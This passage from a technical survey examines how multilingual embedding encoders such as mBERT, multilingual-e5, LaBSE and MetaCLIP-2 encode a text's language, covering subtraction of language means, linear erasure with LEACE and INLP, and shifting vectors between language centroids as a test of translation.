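*MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers, measured language preference directly in 33 retrievers. It counted how often the version of a correct passage in the question's language scored higher than the versions in other languages. On XQuAD, used here with 12 languages, a retriever with no preference would score that version highest about 8% of the time. The table shows the measured rates beside the gains from SHIFT with English questions.

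| Encoder | Question's language scores highest | Gain from the shift |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 99.9% | 0.104 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 93.1% | 0.015 |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 86.4% | 0.007 |
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 84.1% | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 72.8% | 0.004 |
| BGE-M3 | 64.4% | 0.002 |

Ranking the encoders by their gain from subtraction gives almost the same order as ranking them by the strength of their language preference. With only six encoders, and with XQuAD contributing to both columns, the preference is a rough guide to where subtraction helps, but a better one than the overall score. Subtraction helps when the preference is close to total. When the preference is moderate, subtraction changes little, and a correction that removes more than the language differences can do harm, as centering did in BGE-M3.

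This measure also helps explain why switching off language features in *LANGSAE EDITING* greatly improved multilingual-e5-large but hardly changed jina-embeddings-v3. The two models have nearly the same score on XQuAD in *MLAIRE*, 69.9 and 69.0 out of 100. But jina-embeddings-v3 puts the question's language first only 37% of the time, so most of its errors must have another cause. LaBSE puts it first even less often, 24% of the time.

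Some of the strongest current retrievers clearly favor passages in the question's language and still search very well. Qwen3-Embedding-8B puts that language first 76% of the time and scores 92.4 out of 100 on XQuAD. A preference among equally good passages harms search only if it also causes irrelevant passages to rank above correct ones. The bias persists in other retrievers, such as harrier-oss-v1-0.6b, which has a preference of 99.8% and scores 62.6.

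Jang and colleagues suggest that training data may explain the difference. Qwen3-Embedding and llama-nemotron were trained on questions paired with passages in other languages, while the multilingual-E5 encoders were trained to match questions mostly within one language. Because these families also differ in size and design, Jang and colleagues call for a controlled experiment. LAReQA comes close to one with mBERT, raising the score from 0.23 to 0.66 by changing only the language pairing and the batches.

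BGE-M3 still favours English in some respects, even though its language preference is moderate and there is almost nothing for the shift to correct. *When Does Mixing Help?* (Zhu, Huang and Kan, 2026) averaged a question's BGE-M3 vector with that of its translation, in varying proportions. The best mixture beat both unmixed versions in 88 of 105 cases, though choosing the proportion after seeing the results favours mixing. When the collection contained English documents, a purely English question worked best.

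Correcting the vectors also does not change later stages of a search system. Many systems pass the first results to a reranker, a second model that scores them again. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that multilingual rerankers favour English and the question's language, a bias that no change to the index can remove.

Users may want to keep some preference for passages in the language of their question. Jang and colleagues gave a language model the same correct passage either in English or in the question's language. When the question was not in English, the English passage led to fewer correct answers and more replies in the wrong language. In the Belebele example about animals, where the question was in English, the shift removed four irrelevant English passages but also ranked the Chinese version of the right passage above the English one.

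## Whether language can still be read after the means are removed

Centering often improves search, but the vectors may still encode the language of the text. To test this, Libovický and colleagues ran their 73-language probe before and after centering. The table gives its accuracy at the best layer.

| Encoder | Mean pooling | Mean pooling, centered | CLS | CLS, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 96.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
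| XLM-R | 95.0% | 84.6% | – | – |
| DistilmBERT | 95.3% | 82.6% | 95.3% | 82.6% |
| UDify | 95.9% | 85.4% | 93.8% | 85.1% |
| mBERT trained to hide language | 95.1% | 85.5% | 79.6% | 33.7% |

The probe on mBERT's uncorrected vectors identified languages more accurately than two programs built for the task, FastText (91.8% after retraining on the same sentences) and langid.py (90.1%). Libovický and colleagues conclude from the drop in the probe's accuracy after centering that centering removes language information "to a great extent". But the probe still picks the right language out of 73 in 85% of cases, so centering has removed little of the signal.

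The two mBERT figures come from different layers, because the best layer for reading language on the validation sentences was the fifth before centering and the first after it. Accuracy at the fifth layer therefore probably fell somewhat further than the table shows. In XLM-R, the best layer after centering was the eighth. Language remained easy to read there, although it is also the layer where centered vectors found the right translation most often.

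With static word vectors, by contrast, the probe's accuracy across 44 languages fell from 99.5% to 2.3%, the level of guessing, when the means were removed. The 99.5% doesn't measure language identification in the ordinary sense, because someone has to know a text's language to look up its words in the right table of vectors. The 2.3% matters more here, because theory predicts this result for all the encoders.

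### What equal means rule out

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess only if the classes have different means. This holds for any loss that is convex in the predictor's scores, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a probe.

The proof takes three steps. Take all the texts in one language, with centroid c, and a probe that gives a text with the vector e the scores We + b. By convexity,

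average of loss(We + b) ≥ loss(Wc + b)

so the probe does no better on these texts than it would if every one of them sat at the centroid. If all languages share the same centroid, the right-hand side uses the same scores Wc + b for every language. Those scores are a constant guess, so no choice of W can beat the best constant guess.

The converse also holds for cross-entropy. If one language's mean differs from the rest, a linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess by placing a small weight along the difference. Equal means are therefore necessary and sufficient for linear erasure, and centering makes them equal.

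The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear probes, which can use differences in spread that remain after centering. Suppose that, after centering, the texts in language A lie at −1 and 1 along some direction and the texts in language B lie at −3 and 3, in equal numbers. Both means are 0, so a linear probe can't improve on the constant guess. But a probe that squares its input gets 1 for every text in A and 9 for every text in B, so a threshold at 5 separates the languages perfectly.

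The theorem also concerns loss, and accuracy can behave differently. In the same example, a linear rule that answers B when x is greater than 2 is right three times out of four.

| Position x | Language | Score x − 2 | Answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | A | −3 | A, right | 0.05 |
| 1 | A | −1 | A, right | 0.31 |
| 3 | B | 1 | B, right | 0.31 |
| −3 | B | −5 | A, wrong | 5.01 |

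The average loss is 1.42, against 0.69 for giving both languages a probability of one half. The one wrong prediction is so confident that its loss outweighs the benefit of the three right ones. A probe that minimises cross-entropy would therefore not use this rule, although the rule is 75% accurate. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means also don't force AUROC to chance. AUROC measures how often a score ranks a member of one group above a member of the other.

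### Why the probe still reached 85%

Libovický and colleagues computed the centroids from the sentences they used to train the probe. If they averaged all of these sentences exactly as the probe received them, the centered training means are equal and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy can't learn to identify the language from them, which makes an accuracy of 85% very hard to explain. The theorem appeared three years later, so they don't discuss this conflict, and what follows is inference.

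Random error in the centroids is far too small to make languages easy to tell apart after the means are subtracted. With 100,000 independent sentences per language, each average is off by about 0.3% of a standard deviation in each dimension. Across all 768 dimensions, these errors separate two languages by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so even a probe that combined them all would tell the two apart only about 52% of the time.

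A difference between the training and test sentences doesn't explain why a probe can still identify the language after centering. Both sets are random samples from the same Wikipedia text, and mBERT's accuracy was 85.1% on the validation sentences and 85.3% on the test sentences. A shift between samples can change how well a probe generalizes, but it can't create the language information the probe uses.

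The probe also appears to be linear. Libovický and colleagues report that it has 56,000 parameters, and a linear probe with 768 inputs and 73 outputs has 56,137. But some non-linear steps add no parameters, such as scaling the centered vectors to length 1, which can make the language means differ again. For example, the values −1, −1 and 2 average 0, but after scaling they become −1, −1 and 1, which average −1/3. The paper describes no such step.

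Training seems unlikely to settle on weights that raise a probe's accuracy without lowering its loss, and to do so for 73 languages in several encoders. It is possible in principle, because a probe with tiny weights still gives one language the highest score for every text, so its accuracy could take any value.

The most plausible cause is a small systematic mismatch between the centroid and the average of the vectors that the probe received. It could arise if the centroid was an average over tokens while the probe used sentence averages, or if special markers or padding were handled differently in the two cases. A very small mismatch would be enough to reveal the language along a direction in which texts hardly vary. If an offset of 0.01 between two languages remains along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.002, the languages lie five standard deviations apart, and a probe can separate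 them almost perfectly.

A mismatch of this kind would also reconcile the probe results with the search results. Cosine similarity depends on the absolute size of an offset, and an offset of 0.01 hardly changes it. A probe, however, can multiply a small offset by a large weight, so centering could remove nearly all of the offset that disturbs search and still leave enough for a probe to identify the language easily.

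Two other results suggest that the procedure is the source. After centering, accuracy was nearly the same for all five encoders with mean pooling, between 82.6% and 85.5%, although they differ in training and size. Accuracy on the static vectors, which went through a separate pipeline, fell to chance, as the theorem requires. The probe's training loss would settle the question. A constant guess among 73 equally common languages has a cross-entropy of 4.29, so a linear probe with a lower loss on its training sentences would prove that the means were not equal.

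Libovický and colleagues also consider whether centering could add language information, since the program has to know each text's language to choose a centroid. They answer that language-identification accuracy fell, so the net effect was removal. The theorem gives a stronger answer for linear probes, because it applies whenever the means are equal, regardless of how they became equal.

### Training the encoder to hide its language

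The last row of the table describes an attempt to remove language by training instead of subtraction. Libovický and colleagues continued mBERT's masked-word training and attached two language classifiers to each layer. A gradient-reversal layer between each classifier and the encoder flips the sign of the training signal. Each update then makes the classifier better at recognising the language and changes the encoder to make recognition harder.

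This adversarial training reduced language-identification accuracy on the CLS vector from 93.5% to 79.6%. It had almost no effect on mean-pooled vectors, where a newly trained probe reached 95.1%, compared with 96.0% for ordinary mBERT. Libovický and colleagues suggest that a sentence's language shows in its function words and structure, which mean pooling collects from every token.

Such failures are common with adversarial methods. The encoder learns to make the classifiers used in training fail, but a different classifier may find the information elsewhere in the representation. Belrose and colleagues cite work by Elazar and Goldberg in which new classifiers often recovered attributes that adversarial training was meant to remove.

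The CLS results also compare two encoders that differ greatly in how readable their language is. After centering, a probe identified the language of 86.7% of ordinary mBERT's CLS vectors but only 33.7% of the adversarially trained version's. Yet the two encoders found the right translation almost equally often, in 68.4% and 68.6% of searches. Each figure comes from the best layer for that task, which may differ between the probe and search, but there is no sign that more readable language hurt retrieval. However, each search pool contained only one language, the setting where language offsets matter least.

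### Erasing language step by step

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and LEACE edit the vectors of a trained encoder. Both need labelled texts to compute the edit but, like LSAR, can then apply it to texts whose language is unknown.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP, the repeated probing that Gonen and colleagues later applied to mBERT. Each round projects the vectors onto the nullspace of the latest probe, the set of directions that don't affect its output. Multiplying the projections together gives a single matrix that can be applied to any vector.

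One round is rarely enough because, by the theorem, linear erasure requires equal means, and a probe's weights need not point from one mean to another. A probe gives more weight to directions along which texts in the same language vary little, even if the means are only slightly apart there. Deleting those directions leaves much of the difference between the means in place, so the next probe can still identify the language.

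For two classes, a single projection along the difference between the means is enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared this with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

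LEACE extends the idea to any number of classes and also minimises the change to the vectors. Its formula is

e′ = e − W⁺PW(e − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the vectors, W is a whitening matrix and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The computation runs from right to left:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ and whiten the result, so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.
2. Find the directions along which the whitened language means differ, and use the projection P to keep only the part of the vector along them. For L languages there are at most L − 1 such directions.
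3. Undo the whitening, and subtract what comes out from the original vector.

Whitening lets LEACE use correlations between directions to repair some of the damage. In an example adapted from Belrose and colleagues, each text is a vector of two numbers. The first number is the subject, 1 for sport and −1 for law. The second is the subject number plus 1 for German or minus 1 for English. A German sports text is then (1, 2), an English sports text (1, 0), a German legal text (−1, 0) and an English legal text (−1, −2).

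The German mean is (0, 1) and the English mean is (0, −1), so only the second number differs. An ordinary projection sets that number to zero, which turns every sports text into (1, 0) and every legal text into (−1, 0). LEACE instead replaces it with the best estimate of it that doesn't depend on language, which here is the subject, so sports texts become (1, 1) and legal texts (−1, −1). Both methods equalise the means, but the average squared change is 2 for the projection and 1 for LEACE.

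Centering produces the same vectors as LEACE in this example, and Belrose and colleagues show why centering is hard to improve on when the languages are known. With a label for every text, the smallest edit that achieves linear erasure is

e′ = e − c(language) + μ

This is centering followed by adding back the overall mean. If all languages are equally common in the sample, μ is the shared mean, which a centroid shift also keeps. The theorem holds with or without the shared mean, so it can't be used to determine which version works better for search.

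LSAR with its full set of directions also makes the centroids equal, so it achieves linear erasure on the texts used to compute them. Like the ordinary projection in the example, it removes the directions entirely, so it generally changes the vectors more than LEACE does.

Belrose and colleagues tried to erase 18 part-of-speech labels from English BERT's hidden vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a probe still predicted the labels better than always guessing the most common one. When they used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, a linear probe could predict gender no better than chance, but accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

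None of these guarantees covers non-linear probes. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They cite earlier attempts at non-linear erasure, which protected against one family of probes but not others.

### Erasing language from vision-language encoders

A probe shows that language is readable and a successful erasure shows that it is removable, but neither shows that language causes search to fail. Testing that requires erasing the language, measuring search again, and comparing the change with the effect of an equally large edit unrelated to language.

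Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, ran this test on MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, which place images and captions in a common space. Both match images to English or French captions much better than to Swahili ones. Both also separate captions by language. A linear probe trained on translated captions from one collection identified which of 13 languages captions from another collection were in, with 99.8% accuracy for MetaCLIP-2 and 99.7% for SigLIP-2.

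LEACE reduced the probe's accuracy to between 3% and 5%, below the 7.7% expected from guessing. Han and colleagues attribute the below-chance accuracy to computing the erasure on the first collection and testing it on the second. The table shows how often, out of 1,000 images, the encoder ranked the right caption first. The high-resource average covers six languages, and the low-resource average covers Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. The last row shows the results of removing 12 random directions, the same number that LEACE removes.

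| Vectors | MetaCLIP-2, high-resource | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource | SigLIP-2, high-resource | SigLIP-2, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.1% | 44.1% | 63.3% | 21.7% |
| Language erased with LEACE | 77.5% | 43.0% | 64.0% | 21.6% |
| Random directions removed | 78.2% | 43.6% | 63.0% | 21.8% |

Erasing the linear language signal affected search about as little as deleting random directions did. That signal is therefore not why these encoders do badly in Swahili or Telugu.

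The finding does not carry over to same-language bias. Han and colleagues score each language separately, so an image's candidate captions are all in one language and a constant offset mostly cancels out. The English and Chinese vectors of LAReQA's X-X encoder were about as easy to tell apart, but centering nearly doubled the encoder's score in a mixed-language pool, so a probe's accuracy can't distinguish these two cases.

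INLP confirmed the result and illustrates the equal-means theorem. After INLP removed 12 directions, a probe still identified the language of 96% of MetaCLIP-2's captions and 98% of SigLIP-2's, although LEACE had reduced the probe to chance by removing at most 12. After INLP removed 128 directions, the figures were 47% and 50%. In tests that removed 12, 64 and 128 directions, low-resource search scores changed by at most 1.2 points.

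Han and colleagues also trained a neural network to erase the language non-linearly while changing the vectors as little as possible. The erasure failed, as a newly trained non-linear classifier could still identify the language of about 98% of the edited vectors in both encoders. The edits did harm search, and low-resource accuracy in MetaCLIP-2 fell from 44.1% to 27.3%. Because the language was still readable, this drop does not show what removing it would do. Han and colleagues call the test inconclusive, and whether a non-linear language signal affects search remains open.

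They then looked for the cause inside the encoder. Both encoders build a caption's embedding from the hidden vector of a marker at the end of the text. Han and colleagues ran a low-resource caption through the encoder up to three layers before the final projection, replaced the marker's vector with the one from the caption's English counterpart, and ran the remaining layers. Low-resource accuracy rose from 44.1% to 73.4% in MetaCLIP-2 and from 21.7% to 66.6% in SigLIP-2. With the vector of a random English caption, it fell to 7.7% and 5.2%, so the gain came from the matching content, not from the vector being English. For Swahili captions in MetaCLIP-2, a French vector worked even better than an English one.

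The experiment locates the problem before the last few layers. But because it supplies the encoder with the content of a good translation, it can't show whether the encoder fails to extract the meaning of a Swahili caption or extracts it and puts it in the wrong place. Subtracting a mean could help only in the second case, and only if the displacement were the same for every caption.

Further training on translations closed part of the gap without requiring translation at search time. Han and colleagues retrained the first four layers of MetaCLIP-2 and the first three of SigLIP-2 to bring translated captions together. Accuracy on low-resource languages rose to 53.7% for MetaCLIP-2 and 38.8% for SigLIP-2, but a non-linear classifier could still identify the language of 87% and 95% of the captions, respectively.

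## Adding the difference between two language means as a form of translation

If the additive hypothesis held exactly, a centroid shift would turn a sentence's vector into the vector of its translation. Successful retrieval can't confirm this, because the shifted vector only has to be closer to the right sentence than to the others. mBERT allows a stricter test because its output layer turns hidden vectors into words, so researchers can shift an English sentence's vectors towards French and read the output.

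### Shifting mBERT's vectors partway through the network

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Language Representation in Multilingual BERT and its applications to improve Cross-lingual Generalization*, an early version of their work on centering and shifting, ran this test on sentences from XNLI. It has four steps:

1. For each language, average the hidden vectors of all tokens at one layer.
2. Feed a sentence in language A into mBERT without masking any word, and stop at that layer.
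3. Add α(c(B) − c(A)) to every token's vector, where α sets the strength of the shift.
4. Run the remaining layers and read the predicted token at each position.

The conversion rate is the percentage of output tokens, excluding those that both languages use, that belong to the target language's vocabulary. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that appear in a reference translation, in any order. The table gives both for shifts at layer 10.

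| Direction | Converted, α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | BLEU-1, α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → German | 40.2 | 74.8 | 95.2 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| English → French | 41.7 | 75.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| English → Urdu | 61.1 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| English → Swahili | 15.3 | 97.4 | 100 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| English → Chinese | 47.8 | 90.0 | 99.5 | 15.3 | 21.5 | 16.0 |
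| English → Greek | 62.1 | 99.1 | 100 | 7.9 | 14.9 | 19.1 |
| German → English | 45.2 | 67.3 | 79.5 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| French → English | 49.6 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.3 |
| Urdu → English | 29.9 | 83.0 | 96.6 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Swahili → English | 14.7 | 65.6 | 93.6 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Chinese → English | 23.9 | 60.8 | 91.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Greek → English | 30.2 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

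The shift controls the language of the output. The conversion rate, averaged over the twelve directions, rose from 38% to 81% and then 94%. mBERT never produced tokens from a third language, and a negative α always left the output in the source language.

The results for sentence content are much worse. The average BLEU-1 score is 7.7 at α = 1, 9.2 at α = 2 and 9.4 at α = 3, but in seven of the twelve directions the score drops from α = 2 to α = 3. Even these scores may overstate how well the method works, because punctuation and very common words count as matches and the tables give no score for unshifted output.

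One test sentence begins "The girl that can help me is all the way across town." Shifting it towards French at α = 1 produced "girl qui can help me est all la way across town". The function words "that", "is" and "the" changed, while "girl", "help" and "town" stayed in English. This fits Libovický and colleagues' suggestion that function words strongly affect a language's average. At α = 2, "can" became "de" and "across" became "dans", but "girl" and "help" didn't change. At α = 3, the output was mostly commas.

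A simplified version of the output step explains the commas. Suppose the shift came just before the output layer. The score of a candidate word with output vector w would then be

w · h + α w · (c(B) − c(A))

Only the first term depends on the token's own vector h. The second term is the same at every position and favours the words most typical of the target language. As α grows, it outweighs the first, and every position gets the same few frequent tokens. In the experiment, two more layers follow the shift, so the formula is only approximate, but the Chinese output showed the same pattern, and at α = 3 it was mostly punctuation and 的, a very common particle.

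Under the additive hypothesis, α = 1 should be the right strength and anything higher should overshoot. In *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2020), the same group tried all twelve layers and the same three strengths. The best BLEU-1 score came at α = 3 in ten translation directions and at α = 2 in the other two. Even these best scores were low, from 7.8 (English to Urdu) to 23.2 (English to Chinese), and Liu and colleagues call the translation quality "not acceptable".

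Part of the reason may be that the input words were not masked. mBERT could simply reproduce each one, so a shift has to be large enough to overcome that tendency before mBERT predicts a different word. Search has no such requirement, and for most encoders in the SHIFT experiments a full shift (α = 1) worked best.

Liu and colleagues also tried the shift on the XNLI task itself, using an mBERT fine-tuned in English. Average accuracy in eleven other languages rose only from 61.8% to 62.2%, and accuracy in French and Spanish fell slightly. The shift strength that worked best on the development data ranged from 0.2 for Spanish to 2.0 for Chinese. They suspect that accuracy fell in French and Spanish because these languages share many word pieces with English. Some of these pieces mean the same in both languages and others don't, but the shift moves them all by the same vector.

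### Translating single words

Gonen and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to mBERT's output embeddings, without running the network. They averaged the embeddings of tokens drawn from 5,000 sentences per language. To translate an English word, they subtracted the English average from its embedding, added the target language's average, and ranked the whole vocabulary by inner product with the result.

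The test words came from NorthEuraLex, a database that lists translations of about a thousand words. Gonen and colleagues translated from English into eleven languages and kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens in mBERT. This left 2,851 pairs, ranging from 42 in Korean to 452 in Spanish. The baseline ranks the vocabulary by closeness to the unshifted English embedding. Every ranking excludes the English word itself, which would otherwise often come first.

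The third method in the table uses the whole network. It gives mBERT an English sentence of the form "The word 'SOURCE' in LANGUAGE is:", followed by a masked token, and takes the network's predictions for that token.

| Method | Correct word first | In top 10 | In top 100 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted embedding | 3.6% | 24.4% | 57.5% | 4,303 |
| Shifted embedding | 10.5% | 46.3% | 73.7% | 2,458 |
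| Sentence template | 44.9% | 70.3% | 84.5% | 243 |

The shift ranked the correct word higher than the baseline did in 89.8% of cases, so it usually moves a word in a useful direction. But the top-ranked word is still wrong about nine times in ten, so the shift seldom moves a word all the way to its translation.

The correct word ranked first for 11.3% of nouns and 3.9% of verbs. The caption attributes these figures to the sentence template, but they are far too low to be compatible with the template's overall 44.9%, and they fit the totals for the shifted embeddings. As in Libovický and colleagues' sentence search, results were best between related languages, such as Arabic and Hebrew, or French, Spanish and Italian.

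Gonen and colleagues infer from the gap between the template and shift methods that mBERT stores most of its knowledge of translation in a non-linear form. The comparison is only limited evidence for this, because the template draws on all twelve layers and names the target language, while the shift uses only a table of word vectors that don't depend on context. A fairer test of linearity would have been to shift the hidden vectors of words in sentences and score the results on the same word pairs.

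### Changing the vocabulary that XLM-R predicts

Chang and colleagues repeated the hidden-vector experiment with XLM-R on a much larger scale. They shifted vectors from each of 88 languages towards the others, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the predicted tokens came from each language's vocabulary. A token was part of a language's vocabulary if it made up at least one in a million tokens of that language's web text. They left out 945 tokens that nearly all the languages use, mostly punctuation, numbers and short strings of Latin letters.

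The shift alone substantially raised the share of tokens in the target language. Chang and colleagues give exact figures for a stronger edit, which also keeps only the target language's main directions:

x′ = V(B) V(B)ᵀ (x − c(A)) + c(B)

Every token gets B's average value along the other directions. Averaged over layers, the share of predicted tokens in the target vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the source vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. The initial 10% comes from words in both vocabularies.

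Results varied widely between language pairs. More importantly for translation, the experiment counts any word in the target vocabulary as a success, even if its meaning is wrong. It confirms for many more languages that the difference between means controls the output language, but the samples from mBERT show that a change of language can be poor evidence that the content was preserved.

Researchers now also use differences of means to steer generative language models. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), which concerns cultural knowledge, computes its language vectors this way from 1,000 sentences per language. An exact translation isn't needed here, because the model only has to move towards a language or region.

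### What one offset cannot express

Even perfect estimates of the means would not fix some failures in these outputs. The reference translation of the sample sentence contains "m'aider", with the pronoun before the verb. In the shifted output, "me" stays after "help", because the shift changes the vector at each position but not the number or order of positions. This also causes a problem in Chinese, which mBERT splits into single characters. The single token "girl" cannot become the two-character word 女孩, and the output at α = 1 has only 孩, "child".

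Averaging the tokens into a sentence embedding removes the fixed positions, but a shift still moves every vector by the same amount, so it can't add a distinction that the source vectors lack. For example, English "you" can be "tu" or "vous" in French. If the English sentence doesn't indicate which to use, both French versions are correct translations, but the shifted vector can match at most one of them.

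Grammar can make a word's translation depend on the rest of the sentence. In French, "big" becomes "grande" before "maison" (house) and "grand" before "jardin" (garden). With Gonen and colleagues' word vectors, "big" has only one representation, so adding a single offset can't produce both forms. Hidden vectors already reflect the neighbouring words, and any layers after the shift can adjust the result further. The network makes these adjustments, while the offset stays the same for every word.

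Researchers can also test whether the step is constant by comparing pairs of concepts. If the step from English to French is the same for "fire" and "water", the difference between "fire" and "water" is the same in both languages. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) compared such differences across 135 languages in NLLB-200, a translation model. Of 15 pairs of related concepts, fire and water had the most consistent difference, with a score of 0.94. However, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the distance between the two concepts' average vectors. A high score may therefore partly reflect this distance, because an error of a given size changes the direction of a long difference vector less than that of a short one.

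### How much of the step is constant

A single number can summarise how good the approximation is. For each of n translation pairs, let dᵢ be the vector of the sentence in B minus the vector of the sentence in A, and let d̄ be the average of these displacements. Then

share explained = |d̄|² / average of |dᵢ|²

If every displacement is identical, the share is 1. If the displacements point in random directions, it is about 1/n, which is close to 0 for a large sample. The measure works because the average squared displacement splits exactly into two parts:

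average of |dᵢ|² = |d̄|² + average of |dᵢ − d̄|²

The last term is the average squared distance that remains between a shifted sentence and its translation.

Suppose four translation pairs have the displacements (3, 1), (3, −1), (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their mean is (4, 0), with a squared length of 16. The squared lengths of the displacements are 10, 10, 26 and 26, which average 18. The mean displacement therefore accounts for 16/18, or 89%, of the average squared length, but each shifted sentence is still √2, about 1.4, away from its translation.

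If the two languages lay closer together, so that the first entry of every displacement was smaller by 3, the displacements would be (0, 1), (0, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average would be (1, 0) and the share would drop to 1/3, but the shifted sentences would still miss by 1.4. A high share can therefore result from a large gap between the languages as well as from accurate shifting, so it should be reported together with the remaining distance.

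No published study appears to report this share for a multilingual encoder. The closest figures come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026), which examined four generative language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study took the last token's hidden vector for maths problems in eleven languages and measured how much of the squared displacement between translations lies in the subspace spanned by the differences between the language means. It found the ten directions of this subspace in the same way as LSAR.

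The captured share was lowest a little past the middle of each network, where it ranged from 41.5% to 59.2% on new problems from the collection used to find the directions, and from 24.0% to 44.8% on a different collection. A single offset would normally capture less because its direction and length are fixed. The subspace contains the mean difference for every pair of languages, and each problem can extend along its ten directions by a different amount.

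Even the part of the displacement that the language means captured may not be specific to language. In two of the four models, the ten main directions of the activations, found without language labels, captured slightly more on the second collection than the language means did. The results suggest that a constant step would leave much of the displacement unexplained in the middle layers of these models, but they don't apply directly to encoders trained to match translations or to vectors averaged over a whole sentence.

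### Landing nearest to the translation and landing on it

The search results for mBERT look much better than its translated sentences, and the geometry of nearest neighbours explains how both can be true. Let t be the vector of the correct translation, u that of another candidate, and t + r the shifted sentence, so r is the remaining error. The squared distance to u exceeds the squared distance to t by

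|t − u|² + 2 r · (t − u)

The shifted vector is closer to the translation t than to u whenever this expression is positive. If r is perpendicular to t − u, the second term is zero and the translation is closer, however long r is. In a space of 768 dimensions, unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so Pires and colleagues could find the right German sentence among 5,000 more than half the time even if the shifted vectors were far from their targets.

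Some of the remaining error is also systematic, since a projection fitted to translated sentences found most of the matches that centering missed.

A sentence can have several good translations, so a fairer standard than an exact match with one of them is the distance between two wordings of the same content in one language. *Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?* (Bohra and Bohra, 2026) measured this distance for 20,000 English product listings. In multilingual-e5-large, lightly reworded listings had an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.011 from the originals. Spanish machine translations were 0.081 away and Japanese ones 0.113, or about 7 and 10 times as far. In LaBSE, the translations were about 14 and 16 times as far as the rewordings.

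Some of that distance is not due to language. The translation program cut off long listings, and the English rewordings only reordered sentences and replaced a few words with synonyms. Bohra and Bohra measured the displacement without applying a language shift, so their figures don't show how much of it a shift would remove.

Their application converts each embedding into a short sequence of codes that serves as a product identifier. With a converter fitted mostly on English, 89.0% of the rewordings kept the first code of the original, compared with 28.3% of the Spanish translations and 7.7% of the Japanese ones. A program that looks up products by these codes would miss nearly all the Japanese listings, even those whose vectors are fairly close to the English ones.

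In embeddings taken from generative language models without further training, a sentence may not be close to its translation. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) tested 1,500 groups of parallel sentences in 18 languages. The average cosine distance from a sentence to its translation was 85.6% of the distance to an unrelated sentence in the same language. In 36.2% of comparisons, the unrelated sentence was closer than the translation. A constant offset between languages could account for much of this, but confirming it would require measuring either the share of the distance that the offset explains or the distance that remains after correcting for it.

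### Decoding a shifted sentence embedding

The most direct test for sentence embeddings would be to shift one and decode it into text. No published experiment appears to have done this, though suitable tools exist. SONAR, the text encoder from the speech experiments, covers 200 languages and has a decoder that generates text from a single vector. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) extends the system to many more languages. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) uses the SONAR encoder and decoder to simplify texts, which is a similar procedure but doesn't change the language.

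SONAR would need a carefully designed test. Its training penalizes distance between the vectors of translations, as *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) describes, so the difference between language means may already be small. The user also tells the decoder which language to write in, so French output would not prove that the vector had become French. A test could decode three vectors into French: the original English vector, the shifted vector and the vector of a real French translation. If the shift works, it should bring the output closer to that of the real translation.

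Decoders without a language setting have the opposite problem, because the language of their output can reflect their training more than the vector they receive. *ALGEN* (2025) trained models to reconstruct private texts from their embeddings. When a model trained on one language received embeddings of text in another, the reconstruction often came out in English or in the training language. A shifted embedding that is decoded into English might therefore still be close to the embedding of the French translation.

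## How much language signal remains in LaBSE

LaBSE is trained directly to give translations similar embeddings, so subtracting language means should correct less than it does in mBERT or XLM-R. How much language signal remains after training depends on what the training loss penalizes.

### Learning to pick out the translation

Feng and colleagues trained LaBSE as a dual encoder, which encodes the two sentences of a pair separately and compares only their output vectors. The same network encodes both sentences and covers 109 languages. The output is the last-layer CLS vector, scaled to length 1.

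The training task is translation ranking. Each step takes a batch of 4,096 translation pairs, and the network has to pick out each sentence's translation from the 4,096 candidates on the other side of the batch. The 4,095 wrong candidates, known as in-batch negatives, are simply the translations of the other sentences. One processor core could hold only 128 pairs, so 32 cores shared their vectors. For a sentence x with the translation y\*, the loss is

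loss = −log [ exp(κ(x · y\* − m)) / (exp(κ(x · y\* − m)) + Σ exp(κ x · y)) ]

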